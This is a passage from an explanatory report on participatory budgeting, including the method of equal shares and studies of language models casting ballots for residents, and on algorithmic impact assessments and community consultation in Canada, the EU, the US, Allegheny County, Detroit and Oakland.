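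### Who takes part

By around 2000, more than 20,000 people a year took part in Porto Alegre's participatory budgeting, still less than 2% of the population. In smaller Brazilian municipalities, where the process is simpler, participation often reached 20%. In Aarau, 1,703 people voted, or 12% of those eligible, a group that included immigrants and teenagers.

A 2002 survey in Porto Alegre found that, despite low turnout, women, older people, low earners and unskilled workers were overrepresented at the assemblies. However, the elected councillors, who negotiated with officials, tended to have more education and higher incomes than the average resident.

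Members of associations and supporters of the Workers' Party were also overrepresented. The rules may have contributed, because areas usually elected representatives in proportion to attendance, so a neighbourhood association could gain seats by bringing more people to the meeting. Ballots create a similar incentive for a school that can email every parent or a sports club that wants a new pitch. The survey does not prove that associations captured the process, since their members may have wanted the same things as other residents, such as sewers.

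### The method of equal shares

When a city funds the projects with the most votes, one group can win the whole budget even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose ten residents share a budget of 100 and every project costs 20. Six residents vote for the same five projects, and the other four vote for two different ones. The majority's five projects get the most votes and use up the budget, so neither of the minority's projects is funded.

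Under the method of equal shares, each voter gets 10 of the 100 and can spend it only on projects they support. The six voters together have 60, enough for three projects, and the four have 40, enough for both of theirs.

| Group | Share of the budget | Projects funded by counting votes | Projects funded by equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six voters | 60 | 5 | 3 |
| Four voters | 40 | 0 | 2 |

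The method protects minorities whose members agree with each other. If each of the four had backed a different project, none could have paid 20 alone, and 40 would have been left over. Cities therefore add another step to spend most of what remains. The method also cannot correct for uneven turnout. If a club's members cast 40% of the votes, they control 40% of the money, even if they are 2% of the population.

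The Polish city of Wieliczka used equal shares in 2023 for its Green Million programme, and Aarau used it the same year to distribute 50,000 Swiss francs. Each voter in Aarau divided 10 points among at least three projects. Equal shares funded 17 projects, whereas a simple point count would have funded 7. It dropped the third and sixth most popular projects, which were expensive, and added 12 cheaper ones. As a result, 75% of voters got a project they had supported, compared with 50% under the point count.

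*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports that Aarau's website also explained the rule before the vote and afterwards showed how much each district had received. People knew the rule when they proposed projects, which may be partly why their ideas were much cheaper than usual. They might have proposed and voted differently under a simple count, so the comparison between 17 and 7 is only approximate.

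Pournaras reports that 26% more people preferred the new voting methods after the vote than before it, and 44% more thought them fairer, including people whose favourite projects had lost. This is encouraging, but a 44% increase could mean a rise from 25% to 36% or from 50% to 72%. Only 808 people answered the second survey, compared with 3,593 for the first, and they may have been the most enthusiastic.

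Equal shares has drawbacks too. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) applied it to 35 of that city's past budgets. The least satisfied minority did better, but average satisfaction fell, and the rule was harder to explain. Expensive infrastructure also tends to lose. Pournaras suggests funding it in stages, which could work for a network of bike lanes. Sewers, which may be what saved infants in Brazil, are harder to split up.

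### Language models that vote for people

Because so few people vote, some researchers have tested whether language models could fill in ballots on people's behalf. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) used the votes of 180 students in Zurich on 24 possible city projects. They asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 to vote on the same list, with and without a description of each student's district and interests.

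The match between two ballots was scored as the number of projects on both divided by the number on at least one. If two people each choose five projects and have two in common, the score is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. Choosing five at random would score about 0.13 on average. GPT-4 scored 0.18 without the descriptions and 0.30 with them, so even with them it usually got only two or three of a student's five choices right.

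GPT-4's combined ranking was closer to the students', putting about 77% of project pairs in the same order. But changing the order or numbering of the list changed the results, although each ballot came with a convincing explanation. When given the descriptions, GPT-4 also voted too narrowly for each student's own district and interests. The students had given only about half their votes to such projects, perhaps because they cared about other people too.

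*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested AI voters on real ballots from Aarau. The study, since extended to newer models, compared how the models and the people ordered pairs of options. For individual ballots, the average match was 5.7% in the actual vote and 28% in an earlier survey vote, compared with 84.5% in US presidential elections, which offered only two choices. The models included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, which are now well behind the best available, so current models might do better. But a conventional prediction program slightly outperformed them all, which suggests that the limited information about each voter was part of the problem.

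The overall results matched much better than the individual ballots did. The match averaged about 70% under the method of equal shares and a similar rule, well above the figure for simple vote counting. Majumdar and colleagues see this as evidence that fair voting rules can protect elections from AI's mistakes.

A less flattering explanation, which the researchers partly acknowledge, is that equal shares funds many cheap projects that need little support, so the winners do not change much when the voters do. When the researchers removed 80% of Aarau's voters, 84% of the winning projects still won. An AI voter can therefore misjudge nearly everyone's preferences and still produce mostly the same winners.

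The researchers also found that AI ballots could restore some of the winning projects lost when people abstain. But the people they treated as abstainers had actually voted, and were chosen because their survey answers suggested low engagement, little trust or weak digital skills. People who did not vote may want something else, and there are no ballots from them to check the AI ballots against.

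AI could also influence which projects reach the ballot. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) used language models to predict how many votes projects would get in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. Officials with hundreds of proposals might find such predictions useful, but if they dropped a project because it was predicted to be unpopular, no vote would show whether the prediction was right. Under equal shares, a cheap project might have needed only a few supporters to win.

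### What carries over to a community-trained model

A city that uses a residents' model could adopt practices from participatory budgeting. It could decide what the ratings will affect before collecting them, such as how to spend $500,000 on kerb ramps, so that raters know what is at stake. It could also explain its aggregation rule to residents beforehand, as Aarau did.

It should then promise something it can deliver, such as inspecting the 20 lowest-scoring streets by June and building ramps wherever inspectors confirm the need, until the money runs out. If officials skip a street, they should publish a reason that residents can check, such as "The gas company will dig up Station Road next spring", rather than "not feasible". Brazil's experience suggests that keeping a small promise will encourage more participation than breaking a large one.

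A street rating does not have the authority of a ballot. A voter in Aarau who gave 8 points to a playground was choosing to spend public money on it, whereas a rater who gives a photograph of a street 2 out of 4 for inclusivity has not asked the city to rebuild that street. Mill Street's 1.9 reflects a choice even less, because a model inferred it from ratings of other streets. If someone disputes that score, officials have no ballots to recount, as they would after a vote.

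A city could still use a model to help residents choose. Inspectors would first confirm which of the places the model flagged needed ramps. The city could then put those places on a ballot with any sites residents proposed, list the cost of each, and let residents decide which ramps to build first.

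## Impact assessments and community approval before a system is used

By the time residents vote on which ramps to build from a list that a model helped draw up, the city has already decided to use the model. An impact assessment, a structured review of a system's likely effects, is supposed to examine that decision, usually before anyone relies on the system. How much it achieves depends on who carries it out, what questions it covers, and whether a bad result can stop the system from being used.

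### From highways to algorithms

The idea of impact assessments comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before going ahead with major projects that would significantly affect the environment. An agency planning a highway has to describe the likely damage and compare the alternatives, including not building it.

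The Act does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), a case about a planned ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court held that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones. The Forest Service could therefore have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole local herd of mule deer, provided it had followed the procedure.

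Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) adapted the environmental impact statement to automated decision systems in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects. They proposed that before acquiring each system, a public agency should assess it for unfairness and other harms, publish the result, and take public comments. Outside researchers would have access to the system once it was running, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment. Reisman and colleagues accept that environmental impact statements have not stopped environmental damage, but credit them with making agencies more sensitive to it and informing the public.

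They wanted the review to come before the contract, while the public and elected officials can still push back, and to cover systems that a city does not buy. Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After the public found out, the mayor's office declined to renew the agreement. A university could give a city a community-trained model in the same way, and no purchase would prompt questions.

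### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government made assessments compulsory for its own departments under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. (The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government administration.) The directive covers systems that make or support decisions about clients, meaning people or businesses. This includes systems where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A map like Montréal's would not need an assessment, because the directive does not bind cities and does not count streets as clients.

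The current questionnaire, described in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), has two parts. One part has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points. Most of these points depend on the data the system uses (55) and its possible impact (52), including how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. The other part has 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, about what the department has done to manage the risks.

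If a department earns less than 80% of the mitigation points, its score is simply its risk points. If it earns 80% or more, the tool takes 15% off:

final score = 0.85 × risk points

The final score, as a percentage of 169, sets one of four levels:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
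| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Approval from above the programme | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Suppose a federal department wants a model to rank applications for wheelchair ramps at people's homes. The department's answers on the impact assessment add up to 92 risk points (30 for data, 30 for impact and 32 for everything else), which is 54% of the maximum. It has 61 mitigation points, one short of the 62 needed to lower its risk score, so the system is at Level III. At that level, a person must make the final decision on each application, and the head of the department must approve the system.

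One more mitigation point would lower the score to 0.85 × 92 = 78.2, or 46%, and drop the system to Level II. The department could then let the software refuse applicants without a person deciding, even though the applicants and the model would be the same.

Rewarding safeguards makes sense, but the threshold for the discount is abrupt. With the discount, a system with between 51% and about 59% of the maximum risk points drops from Level III to Level II. A system stays at Level IV and goes to the Treasury Board only if it has more than about 88%. Departments near a boundary therefore have a strong incentive to find another point or two for safeguards.

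Consultation counts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department could score nothing for consultation and still get the discount by earning the other 67 points, which are 87% of the total. Departments report on the form whether consultations revealed concerns and how they will address those concerns, but the directive does not require AI Now's public comment period.

Under the instructions, staff should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for safeguards it cannot confirm, but incautious for risk questions. If staff do not know whether a decision is reversible, their answer gets the same score as if the decision were easy to reverse.

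Expert review could catch such gaps. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that systems at Levels II to IV need this review. Reviewers can be academics, researchers from non-governmental organisations, experts from other public bodies or a contractor the department pays. The department could choose a researcher from a disability organisation but does not have to, and applicants for ramps have no reviewer of their own.

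### What departments have published

Departments were slow to publish their assessments. Western News (2024) counted only 18 by April 2024, five years after the directive took effect. Nobody had a reliable count of the systems that needed an assessment, so the number missing is unknown. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) reports that Canada's newer AI register listed 409 systems, but many AI systems in government do not make or support decisions about clients, so this figure can't be used as that count.

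The government has recognised problems with compliance. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified gaps in peer review and unclear timing for publication. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, amendments in 2023 then required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to increase and check compliance. The accompanying draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record complaints and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to find faults. That would be an improvement, because departments complete the questionnaire before launch, when they can only predict what will go wrong.

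Some published assessments contain useful detail. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes one for a model that sorts employment insurance work. According to that assessment, staff randomly check claims where the model predicts no change in benefit, which can reveal cases the model missed.

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), which draws on interviews with officials, found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned immigration. It also found that assessments worked better when people from several disciplines completed them together.

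*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares one of the department's immigration assessments, and a peer review by the National Research Council, with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The assessed system sorts visitor visa applications by risk, which affects how officers handle them.

The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited effects, but visa applicants could not tell how officers had reached their decisions, so they compared cases with strangers and guessed at the criteria. Waiting was also a serious harm in itself, because people could not plan work or family life. Das and colleagues argue that the impact assessment did not adequately capture this harm. If an officer approves a visa after a long delay, a form that covers only the outcome would not record the harm of waiting.

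Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants, and people with quick, easy approvals have less reason to post. Those who do post cannot know whether the sorting system or a backlog caused their delay. The comparison is therefore better evidence of gaps in the assessment's explanation than of the system's effects on people.

### Who decides what counts as harm

The visa assessment illustrates a broader criticism, that an assessor can report low impacts while people continue to suffer harm. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors define so that they can measure and manage them. An assessor may choose impacts that are easy to measure, or that the organisation already knows how to reduce.

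A city could make this mistake with a street map. Suppose its assessor defines the impact as "unequal accuracy" and passes the map because the model predicts older women's ratings as closely as young men's. Publishing a low inclusivity score for a street could still discourage people from opening shops there, and rebuilding the street could raise rents and drive out tenants. The assessment would miss both effects because it only covers accuracy.

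*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) describes Canada's impact assessment as "checklist-style". A checklist has the advantage that every department must answer the same questions. If officials could write their own, a department with an irreversible system could leave out the question about reversibility. Some simplification is also unavoidable, because officials cannot reduce a harm without deciding what counts as a reduction.

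In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst expects organisations, especially companies, to interpret the requirements in ways that suit them and to turn some assessments into empty paperwork. He still supports assessments because they can make developers think about harm while a design is easy to change, and because policymakers can learn from the documents how developers make decisions. On this view, even a flawed assessment can help produce better rules later. That is a fair defence of the policy, but it does little for people whom the system harms in the meantime.

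Metcalf and colleagues want affected people to help define the impacts. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) breaks an assessment into ten components and lists harms and redress separately from impact. An agency using its framework would have to consider what happens to people who are harmed, as well as measure impacts.

In a San José pilot, companies used images of the city's streets to train software that detects potholes, illegal dumping, and tents and vehicles that people live in. According to Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, an advocacy group called the pilot dystopian. The city's privacy office was already working with Data & Society on a process that would let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope. An accuracy test would measure how often the software mistakes a tent for rubbish, but community organisations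 could ask why the city wants to find tents at all. The city could then keep the pothole detector and drop the rest.

Even a well-designed process can start too late. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* found that officials in several European countries often began assessments late in policymaking and did the minimum. In the Netherlands, this left little room to consider alternatives. Officials who have spent a year and most of a budget on a model will find it hard to recommend against using it.

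### EU and US requirements

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list, such as those that decide who gets a public benefit. The assessment must cover:

- how, for how long and how often the body will use the system;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
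- who will oversee it, and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The public body sends the results to a regulator. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the affected groups, but Article 27 does not require it. Ranking streets for repair is not on the high-risk list, so a city that does this with a resident-trained map would probably have no duty under Article 27.

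A 2026 European Commission document gave the start date for the listed systems as 2 August 2026 and noted that an extension was under consideration. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these rules until 2 December 2027. Governments can use the extra time to practise doing assessments. The Netherlands already has its own fundamental rights assessment, and the pilot report by the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommends exploring how to align it with the Act. The report also suggests coordinating assessments when several municipalities use the same algorithm. That would save work, though each municipality would still need to ask its own residents.

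In the United States, the main federal requirement is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place, including testing, human oversight, a way to appeal and an impact assessment. The assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefits, examine its data and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and include an independent review within the agency. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

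The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that required agencies to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights. Under the current version, agencies are to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate, which gives them more discretion not to seek it. Neither version applies to city governments.

### Allegheny County's six meetings

Pandey and Saxena's study of three American cases suggests that even legally required consultation would not be enough. They argue that agencies choose the categories for recording public input before anyone speaks, so a demand not to use a system is left out of the record or recorded as a "concern". They call this the "legibility trap".

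The first case is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, the county has used a model to score the risk to children when someone calls its child-welfare hotline. The score helps staff decide whether to investigate the family. Before and after launch, the county commissioned an ethical review and outside evaluations, and it regarded the process as a good example of responsible practice.

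In a document for the public, the county says that "community engagement has been a priority for the County throughout the project" and mentions six project-specific meetings. But the records name external stakeholders such as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, and Pandey and Saxena found no document that recorded families as participants.

The records also show that people at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and that presenters explained it used only data the county already held. Separate research with affected families had found a deeper objection, that the model treated signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena could not find this objection in the official documents, even as something the county had considered and rejected.

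The ethical review concentrated on accuracy, finding it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate tool. This is a serious point, because refusing a good tool could leave a child in danger. Accuracy also matters for fairness. A study that Pandey and Saxena cite found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which Black and white children's cases were selected for investigation, and that staff reduced this to 9% by using their own judgement. But reducing the disparity does not address the objection of parents who say that needing public assistance should not count against them.

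### Detroit's facial recognition vote

In Detroit, opponents of police facial recognition were able to object in public. The police had used the technology since 2017 under a contract that Pandey and Saxena say was signed without public input. When the city council considered extending the contract in September 2020, Tawana Petty, an organiser, testified that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. Council member James Tate replied, in effect, that crime victims wanted the police to have every available tool. The council voted for the extension.

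Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned a claim about racial injustice into a mere preference, which it could then outweigh with other people's preferences. The exchange suggests this, because Tate answered without addressing why a majority-Black city should accept a technology that other cities had rejected.

Their broader claim that official records filter out refusals fits Detroit less well. The document they analysed for this vote is a news report by the radio station WDET, not the council's record, and it quotes Petty directly. The refusal was recorded and the council overruled it, which better records would not fix. The opponents needed more votes, or a law that made the council answer their argument.

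They partly got such a law in 2021, when Detroit began requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. But the police can bypass these requirements in "exigent circumstances", which the police define, and the council can approve extensions in closed session. Petty warned that repeated extensions could defeat the policy.

### Oakland's commission

Oakland, California, made consultation a condition of approval. After residents organised against a planned surveillance centre at the port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers in 2016. The city's surveillance ordinance requires council approval for any new surveillance technology. Before approving it, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and find that the technology would do the community more good than harm and that civil rights are protected.

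In its document, Allegheny County reports the consultation it carried out. If it had held three meetings instead of six, the document would have been less impressive, but nothing else would have had to change. Oakland's ordinance, by contrast, requires the council to consider the commission's advice before approving a licence-plate reader, and somebody could take the city to court if it didn't.

The commission cannot veto anything, however. Pandey and Saxena describe Oakland as having a "binding no", but the council holds that power, which leaves the commission at the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder. The ordinance matters because it changes the default, so that the police may not acquire a system if nobody makes the case for it.

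The commission also had trouble getting information. In 2021, the advocacy group Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The lawsuit gives only one side's account, but the commission was in a weak position because its nine volunteers had no full-time staff and had to get records from a police department. They could hardly give the council good advice if, the night before a meeting, the department supplied only half of what they had requested.

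The city could help by paying for an analyst who works for the commission rather than the police. It could also make applications lapse if the department does not supply the requested documents within, say, 30 days, so that delay would hurt the department rather than the commission.

### What 22 documents can prove

Pandey and Saxena identify four features that helped Oakland: a power to refuse written into law beforehand, a review body outside the police, a requirement that the city justify the technology, and yearly reports. All four seem sensible, but they come from one partial success, so nobody can tell which of them mattered or whether Oakland's experienced activists would have achieved much the same without them. By 2021, 25 jurisdictions had passed some version of this kind of law. Comparing jurisdictions that have staffed commissions with those that have unstaffed ones would be a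 better test.

Three hand-picked cases are enough to develop a theory but not to test it. All three involve policing or child welfare, where officials have coercive power over people and strong reasons to keep it. In Pickering, public bodies changed their approach to floods after residents helped build a model, although residents had no legal power to refuse anything. This suggests that participants can influence officials without having a veto when no powerful organisation stands to lose.

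The study's use of documents alone also limits what it can show about Allegheny. A public question-and-answer sheet is not a full record of six meetings. Parents may have objected at the meetings, and officials may have listened but left the objection out of the documents. Its absence still means that an outsider could not hold the county to account for its answer. Interviews with people who attended could settle whether the objection was raised and heard.

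The hardest judgements were about omissions, which the two researchers identified by looking for claims in community documents, testimony and press reports that did not appear in official documents. Both researchers coded every document and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not report how often they initially agreed. Other readers might disagree about whether "concerns about poverty" preserves the families' objection or removes its force.

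Even with these limits, the study identifies an easy check for a city. An official can go through the public comments on a system, find each request that the city not use it, and see whether the final report includes the request and an answer.

### When residents trained the model

A city can easily skip this check when the community trained the model, because it can point to the training as proof of consultation. In Montréal, residents supplied the criteria as well as the ratings, which answers part of Metcalf and colleagues' criticism. But they were defining what makes a street good or bad, and someone who does that well may never have thought about the separate question of how a map of those judgements could hurt people.

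The assessment should therefore start with the people who did not take part. For a map like Montréal's, these would include residents of outlying neighbourhoods with poor photographs, people who cannot easily judge photographs because they are blind, and anyone who declined the invitation. Those who declined matter especially because some may have refused on principle. If a tenants' group stayed away because it expected the map to raise rents, counting only the twelve people who agreed to rate streets would miss the strongest objection to the project.

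The raters may also object. Someone who happily scores photographs for a research project may be dismayed to learn that the scores will decide where the city spends money. The city should tell raters about the proposed use and ask whether they support it, preferably before they start and again when it has a specific decision in mind. Otherwise it may be claiming their approval for something they never considered.

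People who ask the city not to use the system must also be able to affect the outcome. The assessment could list each such request, the reasons for it and the city's reply. The council would read this list before a public vote, and the city could not use the model unless the council voted in favour. The assessment should also describe what officials would do without the system, as an environmental statement describes the option of building nothing. If planners would otherwise keep repairing the streets whose residents complain most, using a flawed map might still be fairer.

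The council's reply to an objection has to address the reason behind it. The council does not have to give every objector a veto, because an organised group can demand a ban for selfish reasons. But if tenants say that rebuilding Mill Street will raise their rents, telling them that the model is now more accurate does not address their concern. The city could promise to protect existing tenants, or use the map only to find missing ramps and leave it out of decisions about major rebuilding. It could also decide that the tenants are right and not use the map.
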